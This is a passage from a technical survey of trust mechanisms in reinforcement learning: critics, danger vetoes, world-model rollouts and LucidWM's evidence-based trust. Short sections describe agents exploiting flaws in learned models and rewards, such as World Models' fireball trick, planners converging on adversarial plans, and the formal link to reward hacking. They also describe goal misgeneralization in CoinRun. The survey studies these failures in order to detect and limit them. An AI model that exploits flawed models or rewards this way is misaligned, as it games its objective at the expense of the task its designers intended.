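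### Using the critic to catch the actor's mistakes

Schaeffer (2021), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines*, built an agent called the Metacognitive Actor Critic, which flags its own action as a mistake whenever the advantage is negative. Three separate networks compute the policy (the "actor"), the state value and the action value. In the test task, the agent receives a short series of noisy readings from the left and from the right. The readings average zero on one side and more than zero on the other, and the agent has to pick the side with the higher average.

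Schaeffer adjusted the difficulty until the actor was right on 69% of trials. The critic flagged 48% of the wrong choices, and 62.6% of the choices it flagged were wrong. These figures are enough to fill in all four cases, as shares of all trials:

| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Not flagged** | 59.8% | 16% (overtrust) |
| **Flagged** | 9.2% (distrust) | 15% |

Unflagged choices were right 79% of the time, so the flag is informative. Since there are only two sides, reversing every flagged choice would have raised the success rate from 69% to about 75%.

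The critic could also flag wrong choices that the policy had given a probability above 90%. A gate based on the policy's probabilities would probably have let those through. Schaeffer concludes that the critic had learned something the actor had not yet learned. This advantage may be temporary, because an actor usually learns from its critic's estimates and could catch up with more training. The experiment used only one simple task, so it provides no evidence about new layouts.

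Defining a mistake as an action with negative advantage is narrow, because negative advantage only means that the action is worse than the policy's average. In a room where every action ends in lava, all the advantages are zero, so the critic flags no mistakes. The state value would show that the room is hopeless, but it cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones.

In Schaeffer's full design, an agent with spare time samples several possible actions, uses the critic to estimate the value of each, and can then take the one with the highest estimate. Choosing this way introduces an additional error.

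### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Imagine four actions, each truly worth 5. The critic's estimate of each one is off by exactly 1, upwards or downwards with equal probability and independently of the others. Each estimate is unbiased, because it averages 5. But the highest of the four is 6 unless all four errors are downward, which happens one time in 16. The expected value of the maximum is therefore

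6 × 15/16 + 4 × 1/16 = 5.875

The agent expects 5.875 but gets 5, because taking the maximum selects the estimate with the most favourable error. The bias grows with the number of actions. The expected maximum is 5.5 with two actions and almost 6 with ten.

Many critics then learn from their own inflated estimates. In Q-learning, the training target for an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If γ is 0.9 and the highest estimate at one decision is 0.875 too high, the estimates one step earlier become about 0.79 too high. If those estimates also have new errors of the same size, taking their maximum adds another 0.875, and the estimates two steps back are about 1.50 too high. Over a long episode the excess approaches 7.9, which is more than the actions are worth.

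*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how inflated value estimates can easily destabilise training in three Procgen games with frequent rewards (BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot). A method that limits this inflation substantially raised scores on unseen levels of these games, but scores don't measure how accurate the value estimates became.

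Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second set is no more likely than usual to overestimate an action that the first set overestimates. A more cautious rule takes the lower of the two estimates for each action before choosing. The table shows the expected estimate under each rule, with errors of 1 as before. The best action is worth 5 in both columns.

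| Rule | Four actions worth 5 | One action worth 5, one worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest estimate from one set | 5.88 | 5.25 |
| Choose with one set, value with the other | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Take the lower of two estimates for each action, then the highest | 5.37 | 4.69 |

The last column shows that double estimators can also underestimate, because the first set sometimes picks the worse action and the second set then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's lower value. In practice, both networks usually learn from the same experience, so their errors are not independent, and neither rule can remove an error they share.

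Missing data makes overestimation worse. An agent that keeps learning as it acts will try an overrated action, get less than it expected and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed record cannot. Suppose the record covers three of the four actions well, so their estimates are off by only 0.1, but contains no example of the fourth, whose estimate is off by 4. Half the time that estimate is 9, and the agent picks the action it has no data on. The expected maximum rises to 7.04. An agent that has finished training has a similar problem in a new layout, because new experience no longer corrects its critic.

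### Pessimistic critics and the good actions they reject

One remedy for missing data is to make the critic deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the agent might consider and pushes up the values of actions in the record. In the simplest version, where the critic is a table of values, each update sets

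Q(s, a) = target − α × (μ(a) / β(a) − 1)

The target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. β(a) is the fraction of recorded choices in that state that were *a*, μ(a) is the probability of *a* under a policy the designer wants to guard against, and α sets how strong the pessimism is.

Suppose 90% of the recorded choices were action A, truly worth 5, and 10% were action B, truly worth 7. If μ is 0.5 for each action and α is 1, the estimated value of A rises to 5.44 and that of B falls to 3. The agent takes A because it distrusts B, the better action. It would choose B only if α were below 0.45.

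The size of the penalty depends on how rare the action is in the record, not on how inaccurate its estimate is. In a record of 10,000 choices, B appears 1,000 times, which may be enough to estimate its value well. But unless the designer lowers α, the penalty is the same as in a record of 100 choices.

Distrust of this kind can also last longer than overtrust. While an agent is still learning, it keeps trying the actions it overrates, and the results correct its estimates. It rarely tries the actions it underrates, so those estimates can stay too low unless the agent sometimes explores at random.

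### Levels with the same best move but different values

New layouts also cause a problem that affects critics more than policies. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates it with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the right. The opening screens have different backgrounds but the same arrangement of objects, and the best move in both is to go right. A standard PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. The reward for finishing is 10, so with the study's discount of 0.999 per step, the starting positions are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

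The screen shows only part of the level, so the critic cannot estimate the distance to the goal from the visible objects. It can still fit the training levels by memorising incidental features, such as a black background in the short level and a blue one in the long level. Those associations are useless in a new level. The policy does not need them, because going right is correct against either background.

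Raileanu and Fergus tracked critics' value predictions through a Ninja level. A critic trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly with each step, as the true value does, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. A critic trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. They also trained six agents on different numbers of levels and found that those trained on more levels scored better on new ones but predicted value less accurately. This correlation is weaker evidence, because more levels are harder to memorise and also teach the policy more. The two results could therefore appear together even if memorised values did the policy no harm.

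Policies and critics often share most of a network, so features that the critic memorises can also mislead the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that a shared network can become good at predicting value but poor at improving the policy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the critic its own network and trained the policy's network to predict the advantage. Their agent scored about 62% higher than PPO on new levels across Procgen's 16 games. When they kept the separate critic but trained the policy's network to predict value instead, the agent did worse on new levels, so the separate critic does not explain the whole gain.

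Such scores also depend on how the agent chooses its actions at test time. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a policy that scored 5.1 times chance on new levels, but below chance when it always took its most probable action. Raileanu and Fergus used the same test set-up for every method, so this problem should affect their comparison less.

For a trust mechanism, the most important result is that the separate critic's predictions still rose linearly through the level. The separation protected the policy from the critic's memorisation, but the critic still appeared to memorise. A gate that used the critic's value estimates as trust weights would have the same problem.

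The advantage looks more promising than the value. Wasting one step reduces the expected return by about 0.01 in either Ninja level, even though the levels' values differ by 0.25. Raileanu and Fergus found that the predicted advantage did not clearly depend on the step number, which makes it less likely that the prediction relies on a memorised level length. But a trust weight must also rank good actions above bad ones on new levels, and the agent's score does not measure whether it does.

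In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation more directly by estimating how much information a network's features contain about which training level the agent is in. When PPO agents in Procgen had separate actor and critic networks, the critic's features contained 35% more of this information than shared features did, and the actor's contained 20% less.

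Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects parts. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but to predict its total reward it needs to know how many parts are left, which varies from level to level. In this example, the most compact features that predict value perfectly do not contain enough information to choose the right action.

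Garcin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a policy's average return can drop between its training levels and the full range of levels:

drop in return ≤ √(2D² × I / N)

Here *I* is the information that the actor's features contain about the level, *N* is the number of training levels, and *D* is a constant chosen so that no return exceeds D/2 in absolute value. Reducing *I* by 20% lowers the limit by about 11%. The theorem covers the policy's return but not the critic's errors, so the 35% increase suggests but does not show that value estimates will be poor on new levels.

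Raileanu and Fergus argue that separation is not enough by itself, citing earlier work in which agents with fully separate networks trained very poorly. Garcin and colleagues, however, found that separation improved PPO's scores on both training and new levels. Both groups agree that predicting value takes more level-specific information than choosing actions.

### What the critic valued in CoinRun

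A critic can also learn to value the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) compares the actor and critic of a CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. The comparison used 950 images from different stages of the game, some with a coin visible and some without. The critic's output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

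The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic assigned the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent guided by those values should have stopped there or come back, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and that neither had learned to go for the coin.

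This is discouraging for any mechanism that uses the critic to check the actor. Both learned from the same levels and the same reward, so the critic is not an independent check. When the coin is in the middle of a level, running past it brings the agent closer to the wall, which raises the critic's value estimate. The advantage would probably be positive, and a check like Schaeffer's would not flag it. The actor's choices and the critic's estimates clearly conflict only at the wall, after the agent has missed the coin.

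### A danger critic with a veto

A danger critic learns from accidents instead of task reward, so it can rate an action as dangerous even when the ordinary critic rates it highly. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) combines a danger critic with two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy is a fallback that tries to steer the agent back to safety.

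The critic assigns a danger of 1 to any state that violates a safety constraint, such as a collision. In every other state,

danger now = γ × expected danger at the next step

A violation ends the episode, so if γ were 1, the danger would be the probability of an eventual violation. With γ below 1, the danger also depends on how soon the violation would come. In one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the threshold for a veto was 0.3. If a collision is certain to happen in five steps, the danger is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which triggers a veto. If it is certain to happen in six steps, the danger is 0.26, and the agent may proceed. One minus the danger is therefore not a calibrated estimate of the chance of avoiding an accident, even when the critic has learned its target perfectly.

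The method works as follows:

1. Collect examples of violations, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, and use them to train the critic and the recovery policy in advance. For the navigation task above, the record had 8,000 steps, of which 455 involved violations.
2. At each step, let the task policy propose an action and have the critic estimate its danger.
3. If the danger is above the threshold, let the recovery policy choose the action. Otherwise, carry out the proposed action.
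4. Record the result for the task policy as if the agent had carried out the proposed action, so that the task policy learns which proposals lead to a detour.
5. Update the critic and both policies with the new experience.

The fourth step is essential. Without it, the agent rarely completed its task in the simulation where Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this.

One version of the recovery policy learns to choose the action with the lowest estimated danger. This creates the overestimation problem in reverse, because the lowest estimate is often the one that most understates the danger. To counter this, the researchers train two copies of each critic and use the higher of the two danger estimates and the lower of the two reward estimates. The other version plans ahead with a world model and uses the danger critic to score its plans.

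Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and a physical surgical robot. They measured the ratio of successes to violations, which was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the robot. They also report how often the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the share of violations for which the critic had not triggered a veto:

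| Task | Recovery by least estimated danger | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 17% | 14% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 5% | 2% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 45% | 73% |
| Maze, from images | 28% | 42% |
| Physical robot avoiding obstacles, from images | 100% | not tested |

These are shares of the violations that happened, so they do not measure how many accidents the vetoes prevented. They also overstate the critic's performance, because a veto that came too late counts as a failure of the recovery policy. Even so, the critic missed a larger share of violations when an obstacle moved or when it worked from images. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. This would have helped little on the physical robot, where the critic had not triggered a veto before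 any of the violations.

The study does not count needless vetoes, so its figures cover overtrust but not distrust. Two results are indirect signs of distrust. Recovery RL had a clearly lower success rate than the next best method only in the task with the moving obstacle, which could reflect needless vetoes or just a weak recovery policy. Maps of the critic's output also show that when γ is too high, high danger estimates spread so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

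Needless vetoes, like underestimates of an action's value, can also be hard to unlearn because the critic learns only from actions the agent carries out.

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained and tested each danger critic in the same environment, so their results do not show whether a critic would work in a new layout. It almost certainly would not in the simplest navigation tasks, where the agent observes only its own coordinates and the critic can learn only where the obstacles were. If someone moved a wall, the critic would block harmless moves at the old position and allow collisions at the new one until further experience corrected it. A critic that works from images could in principle detect the moved wall, but only if it could reliably recognise walls in places where it had not seen them before.

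## Trusting imagined futures

To try out a course of action in its world model, an agent starts from its current state and picks an action, and the model predicts the next state and the reward. They repeat this from each predicted state for a set number of steps. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout. A planning agent compares many rollouts, carries out the first action of the best one and usually plans again at the next step. Other agents train their policy on rollouts. In both cases, a critic can estimate the value of what follows the last imagined step.

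### How small errors grow

Only the first prediction in a rollout starts from something the agent has observed. Every later prediction takes an earlier one as its input, so it carries that prediction's error forward and adds its own. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) examined this compounding in simulated and real systems. They found that the system itself had the strongest influence on the size and shape of the error, more than how they collected the data or trained the model.

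The error in an imagined future depends heavily on the system being predicted, as well as on the model's accuracy. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 cm, always in the same direction, and the system multiplies any existing error by a fixed factor at every step. The factor is below 1 for a ball settling in a bowl, because small differences in its position die out, and above 1 for a pole balanced on end. After 15 steps, the error is 4.8 cm with a factor of 0.8, 15 cm with a factor of 1, and 72 cm with a factor of 1.2, although the model is equally accurate at each step in all three cases.

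Real rollouts can do worse, because errors also push the imagined state into regions that the training data covers poorly, where the model is already less accurate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

### When planning longer makes the plan worse

A planner adds to the problem by choosing the rollout with the best predicted result. A plan can look good because it is good or because it hits a flaw in the model, and the same selection effect inflates a critic's highest estimate. In *World Models* (2018), an agent that practised inside its model of a video game found a way of moving that extinguished enemy fireballs in some rollouts, but this did not work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this kind of exploitation. It proves that every case can be recast as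 reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward, but that some reward hacking cannot be recast as model exploitation.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens to a common planner, the cross-entropy method. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples the next 300 from around those 30. It normally does this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round, on 148 problems in which the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that they were getting closer to the goal throughout.

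By the thirtieth round, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. This task may be an extreme case, because some position labels in its training data did not match the images. But of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven ended up failing on 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved earlier, and the other six on at most 8%.

Trust weights based on the prediction itself would not have helped. On the two tasks tested, the predicted cost, the distance of the predicted end state from familiar data and several other novelty scores separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63. The planner had selected every plan because its predicted outcome looked right, so failing and successful plans had similar scores.

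Tian and colleagues had more success with a check that the planner had not already optimised. A small separate network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. The planner penalises plans whose actions do not match that estimate. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% without changing the world model.

### Short rollouts and disagreeing models

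Earlier methods limit trust in imagination in cruder ways. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) kept rollouts short and started each one from a real recorded state, so errors had little time to grow. Other methods train an ensemble of several world models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the predictions may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual measure of disagreement, the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean prediction. If three models place an object at 4, 5 and 6, their disagreement is 0.67. If all three place it at 5, their disagreement is 0, even if the object is really at 9.

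Some methods use this number to lower the imagined reward, as MOPO does, or to end the rollout, as MOReL does. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty at that point, and *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to keep unreliable rollouts out of training.

Ensemble disagreement can rank prediction errors well and still greatly underestimate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested an ensemble of five models that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Over rollouts of 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match in order. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than the spread of the five predictions, compared with the roughly 68% expected if that spread were a correct standard deviation.

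Singh traces part of the gap to the design of the ensemble. The five models share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The software also feeds the average of the five predictions back to each model at every step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the figure rose from 4.6% to 33%.

A designer can't fix this by multiplying the spread by a constant, because the necessary factor was 6.6 for predictions one step ahead and 31 for predictions 100 steps ahead. The study covers one robot with one way of walking, and Singh trained no policy, so how much the error would harm an agent is unknown. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls ensembles of five models inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100 instead.

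### From evidence to trust in LucidWM

Wen and colleagues, who developed the Lucid World Model (LucidWM), argue instead that doubt about a prediction should depend on how much experience supports it, not on how sharp it is or how well several models agree. Separate work by Hansen and Wang (2026) makes this a reasonable starting point. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they trained a world model on 210 tasks and concluded that its errors came essentially from missing data for particular combinations of state and action.

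In symbols, the doubt that LucidWM calculates from its total evidence, *S*, is

u = W / (W + S)

where *W* is a constant, usually 2. LucidWM does this separately for each of the variables that describe a state (32 variables with 32 possible values each in two of the four versions tested). The proportions of the evidence for the different values give the prediction. Suppose a variable has three possible values, and the agent has taken a certain action in a certain state eight times. The first value followed six times, the second twice and the third never. If the evidence matches these counts, *S* is 8 and the doubt is 0.2. The model's prediction is then 80% what it observed and 20% an even spread over the three values, which gives probabilities of 67%, 27% and 7%.

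Standard world models of this type also mix in an even spread, but its share is fixed, at 1% in the widely used DreamerV3. By the formula above, a fixed share of 1% amounts to claiming 198 units of evidence for every action in every state, including actions the agent has never tried. LucidWM keeps this 1% as the lowest possible doubt and rescales so that trust is 1 at that level:

trust in a step = (1 − u) / (1 − 0.01)

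Here *u* is the average doubt over all the variables. A doubt of 0.2 gives a trust of 0.81, and a doubt of 1 gives a trust of 0.

The trust in a whole rollout is the product of the trusts in its steps. Wen and colleagues also considered attaching the doubt to each imagined state and carrying it forward, but in a trained model of a running cheetah this gave the same doubt at step 15 as at step 1, because each step's own doubt almost completely replaced the doubt carried forward. A product can't rise again at later steps, so after two steps with a doubt of 0.4 each, trust in everything that follows is at most 0.37.

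LucidWM uses trust both when it learns from rollouts and when it compares plans. In learning, the value of an imagined step combines the reward at that step with two estimates of what comes later, the critic's value for the next state and the total of the imagined rewards beyond it. A standard agent gives the imagined rewards a fixed share, λ, often 0.95. LucidWM multiplies that share by the trust in the step:

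return now = reward + γ × [(1 − λ × trust) × critic's value + λ × trust × return from next step]

As trust falls, the agent relies less on imagination and more on the critic. Wen and colleagues calculate the effect for an eight-step rollout with a doubt of 0.4 at steps three and four. The estimate that uses all eight imagined steps gets a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.70.

Shifting trust from the world model to the critic helps only if the critic is more accurate. Wen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of the return. They prove that lowering trust in a step reduces this bound only when the model's later errors are larger, on average, than the critic's error per step. That condition may fail in a new layout, because the critic has no more experience there than the world model.

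### Choosing between two plans

When the agent compares plans, LucidWM multiplies each imagined reward by the trust in the steps that lead to it, so the untrusted share counts as zero. The table applies this rule to two hypothetical three-step plans, each ending in a state with a reward. Rewards are not discounted, and none follow that state.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each step | 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 |
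| Trust in the whole plan | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Imagined reward | 10 | 5 |
| Score | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The agent picks plan B and gains 5. If it was right to doubt the last step of plan A and the reward is not there, it has avoided overtrust. If the doubt was unfounded, it has given up half the reward it could have had.

The choice depends on the exact level of trust. Plan A would win if the trust in its last step were 0.56 instead of 0.5. A mechanism that always ranks good steps above bad ones can therefore still choose the wrong plan, so this kind of planner needs calibration as well as discrimination. LucidWM's trust measures the share of a prediction that rests on evidence, so a trust of 0.43 does not mean a 43% chance of getting the reward. The score would be the expected reward if trust were instead the probability that a prediction holds, and a failed prediction meant no reward.

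Multiplication also favours short plans. In Crafter, an open-world game with caves and lava, median trust had dropped to 0.42 by the sixth step even in rollouts that started from calm scenes, so a reward six steps away counted for less than half as much as an equal reward now. In one rollout where lava appeared in the real game but not in the imagined one, trust was 0.16 at the same step, so the mechanism did respond to the error.

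Counting the untrusted share as zero is cautious only when rewards are positive. If plan A ended in an accident with a penalty of 10, its score would be −4.3 instead of −10, so doubt would make the accident look less serious. The same happens in a task where the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal, because doubtful steps seem to lose less than familiar ones. A designer could avoid this by choosing a fallback value below the worst plausible outcome, but that would bring back the distrust of a pessimistic critic.

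### A room the agent had never entered

Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM's doubt score in a first-person maze where one room was closed during training. They then opened its door, sent the agent along the same routes in the old and new mazes, and measured how well the score ranked views of the new room above familiar views. The new room's walls had textures the agent already knew, so the layout changed but the appearance changed little.

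They repeated the test with four existing world models, each with and without LucidWM's changes, and with up to 11 rival signals per model. These signals included the entropy of the prediction, ensemble disagreement and the error in redrawing the current image.

| World model | AUROC of LucidWM's doubt | AUROC of the best rival | Rivals below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 11 of 11 |
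| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 7 of 10 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 5 of 10 |

LucidWM's doubt signal was the best for all four models, although a few others were nearly as good for EMERALD and OC-STORM. Each figure is an average over five training runs, but all the runs used the same maze and the same new room.

The error in redrawing the image scored far below chance, with an AUROC of 0.05 to 0.09 for the three models that could provide it. If low error had been taken as the sign of a new room, the AUROC would have been 0.91 to 0.95, which is better than LucidWM's doubt for two of the three. A designer could not have known beforehand to use the signal this way, and the direction might change in another maze. But the result suggests that views of the new room were easier to redraw than most familiar views. The rooms therefore differed in visual complexity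 as well as novelty, which may account for part of any signal's score.

A second set of tests replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones. LucidWM's doubt rose by factors of 1.15 to 5.62, more than any rival signal in all 16 combinations of world model and task. These ratios are weaker evidence than AUROC because they don't measure how well a signal separates rollouts with random actions from those with the original ones. A signal that always rises from 100 to 102 separates them perfectly, though its ratio is only 1.02. A signal whose average triples may still have values that overlap heavily between the two conditions.

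### Vetoes and the repainted room

Wen and colleagues used a simple veto to let doubt affect the agent's behaviour in the maze. The alarm level is the 99th percentile of doubt on familiar views. If doubt stays above that level for three views in a row, the agent turns away and then its policy resumes. On two altered maps, 143 of the 145 vetoes fired when the agent was in a changed room: all 127 on the map with the opened door, where the agent was in the new room, and 16 of 18 on a map where part of a dead end had been repainted.

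These counts show that the veto fired in the right places, but not that the vetoed actions were wrong. The new room might have contained a shortcut, in which case the agent turned away out of misplaced distrust, and the counts can't distinguish that from sound caution.

With the dead end repainted, Wen and colleagues ran the same agent twice from the same start, once with the veto and once without. The two runs were identical for 24 steps. Then the veto fired, and the agent turned round, left the dead end and reached the goal at step 190. Without the veto, it circled in the repainted area until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362.

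This is one controlled run, so it shows that a veto can help but not how often it does. The setting also suits this veto, since turning round is nearly always a good move in a dead end. An agent that turned round at random moments might have escaped early too. Comparing the veto with random turning matters because, in the experiments on asking for help, random requests often did as well as requests based on confidence scores. The run also does not test the multiplication of trust, since the veto depends only on doubt about the agent's current surroundings.

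The doubt rose in the repainted room even though every route through the dead end was the same as before, so it was a response to appearance there, not layout. It set off the alarm in that room under all 28 combinations of alarm level and duration that Wen and colleagues tried. They write that the doubt "reads the structure beneath the pixels", and the opened room partly supports this, because the doubt rose there although the walls looked familiar. An agent with this mechanism can detect that something is unfamiliar, but not whether the change affects what it should do.

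In the controlled run the alarm was probably useful, because an agent that circles for more than 200 steps seems to have been confused by the paint. A policy that ignored wall colour would not have had this trouble, and the alarm would only have interrupted it. LucidWM's alarm is based on the world model's experience. Whether it is sound caution or unwarranted distrust when the walls are repainted also depends on the policy's competence, which LucidWM does not measure.

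Crafter provided a broader test of choosing by trust. At every step, the agent imagined eight futures of 15 steps each and took the first action of the best one. Weighting the futures by trust changed its choice 43% of the time. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, deaths fell from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, or about 7%, and the median lifespan rose from 236 to 253 steps. Both differences were statistically significant, though the drop in deaths only narrowly (p = 0.041). This is better evidence than the run in the dead end, because it covers many worlds and tests the product of trusts directly, but the benefit is much smaller.

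### What the evidence counts

LucidWM uses evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs both a prediction and the amount of evidence behind it. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues conclude that these amounts are meaningful only relative to each other (*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, 2024). Training rewards accurate predictions, and a network can make the same prediction with many different amounts of evidence. In the example of the eight tries, probabilities of 67%, 27% and 7% fit the data equally well whether the network outputs 8 units of evidence or 198.

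Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, add that many of these methods train the evidence towards a target that does not depend on the number of examples. In their view, the methods detect unfamiliar inputs but do not measure how much the network has learned. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the technique to search results, takes the milder position that evidential uncertainty is a useful heuristic but not an exact measure.

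To address the problem, Wen and colleagues use the part of training that pushes evidence towards zero. They prove that this pressure selects the smallest amount of evidence compatible with a prediction, so an action the agent has never tried correctly has a doubt of 1. However, the proof treats every combination of state and action separately, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across all of them. A network can therefore assign evidence to an untried action because it resembles one the agent has tried.

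The proof also has an awkward consequence for random events. As experience grows, the doubt falls only as far as the number of possible values multiplied by the probability of the least likely one. If three values occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the doubt never drops below 0.6, however often the agent tries the action. For a fair coin it stays at 1, whereas a simple count of experience would give a doubt of 0.002 after 1,000 tosses.

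The agent would thus distrust something it understands well, because the doubt doesn't distinguish chance from ignorance. The effect should usually be mild, because a variable with 32 values will normally have some that almost never occur. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method errs towards doubt when every outcome has occurred.

Their training records also suggest that the level of doubt is a loose guide to the size of the error. Over one run, as experience grew from 48,000 to 180,000 steps, the error in one-step predictions fell nearly 25-fold, while the doubt only halved, from 0.194 to 0.093. Doubt moved in the right direction but on the wrong scale, much as Singh found for ensembles. This matters little for the veto, which depends only on whether doubt is unusually high compared with familiar views, but it matters more when the agent compares plans, because it multiplies the trusts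 and uses the product directly.

### Rollouts that drift back to the familiar

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that an imagined future can become more familiar as it goes wrong, whereas both ensembles and evidence counts rely on it becoming unfamiliar. The researchers studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, which compresses images into a learned code and predicts how the code will change. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk.

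To measure the true error, Berger and colleagues trained the model to translate its code into body positions. They then carried out the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the imagined and simulated positions over 50 steps. The error grew steadily, but disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors did not. It stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states, and in rollouts from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level.

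Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the model has learned to predict states like those in its training data, so its predictions in an unfamiliar rollout drift back towards such states. Suppose a walking figure stumbles in a way the model has never seen. The model may predict that the figure recovers within a few steps and walks on, while the real figure is on the ground. Every step after the imagined recovery looks like ordinary walking, so the members of the ensemble are unlikely to disagree about it.

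The drift also makes the agent too optimistic. A trained agent spends most of its time doing well, so familiar states tend to have high rewards. The model consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes wrong estimates of uncertainty from accurate warnings that a planner ignores. This failure is a wrong estimate of uncertainty, so a more careful planner would receive no warning and would not correct it.

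The fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starting states is weaker evidence of a pull towards familiar states than it looks. Berger and colleagues chose as unfamiliar the ten starting states with the highest disagreement. Extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones, so disagreement would probably have fallen somewhat even without such a pull. The researchers also describe their maps of the drift as observations, not definitive findings. The rollouts from familiar states are more convincing, because their error grew while disagreement stayed low throughout.

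LucidWM multiplies the trust in each step of a rollout, which protects against only one of these two patterns. If doubt rises at an error and then falls, the product stays low for the rest of the rollout, which is an advantage over a signal computed from one step at a time. But if a rollout starts in a familiar state and drifts away from reality through familiar-looking steps, the trust in each step is close to 1, and so is the product.

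Wen and colleagues report that doubt ended above an alarm level in nine out of ten rollouts of 40 random actions. But random actions are a lenient test because they push the model into unfamiliar situations harder than the agent's own policy would.

A more informative test ranked imagined steps by trust, removed the least trusted fifth and measured how much this lowered the average error. On one task, removing steps by multiplied trust reduced the error by 32%, compared with 19% when using the doubt of single steps. But on the three tasks where Wen and colleagues compared trust with a simple step counter, removing the latest steps worked about as well. Much of the benefit of ranking by trust therefore came from later predictions being worse, which an agent with short rollouts already takes into account without any trust mechanism.

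When Berger and colleagues compared only steps at the same distance into the future, which a step counter can't tell apart, removing the least trusted fifth reduced the error by 11% on average over ten runs, compared with 3.6% when they used entropy to choose which steps to remove. LucidWM's trust therefore contains some information about which rollouts have gone wrong, but most of the error remains in steps that it trusts. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates can't solve the problem alone, and that the way these models represent states has to change.

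## Letting trust decide what the agent learns from

Most of the mechanisms described so far determine what the agent does next. Some also determine what it learns, as LucidWM does when it weights imagined rewards by trust. Errors in such a weight are harder to correct, because the weight affects both which experience the agent collects and how much the agent learns from that experience.

When trust decides what an agent learns from, overtrust can reinforce itself. The agent relies on a wrong output, acts on it, and learns mostly from the situations that follow. Disappointing results normally correct an estimate that is too high, as they do for a critic that is still learning. The error persists if the agent never uses those results to update the estimate, or if the reward itself is wrong.

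Distrust can last without any such fault. Suppose one action always earns 4, and another earns 0 or 12 with equal probability, for an average of 6. An agent tries each once, then always takes whichever has the higher average so far. If the second action earned 0 on its first try, the agent never takes it again, so it never learns that this action is better on average. If it earned 12, the agent takes it again, and later results correct the estimate.

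### A misleading model of a mentor

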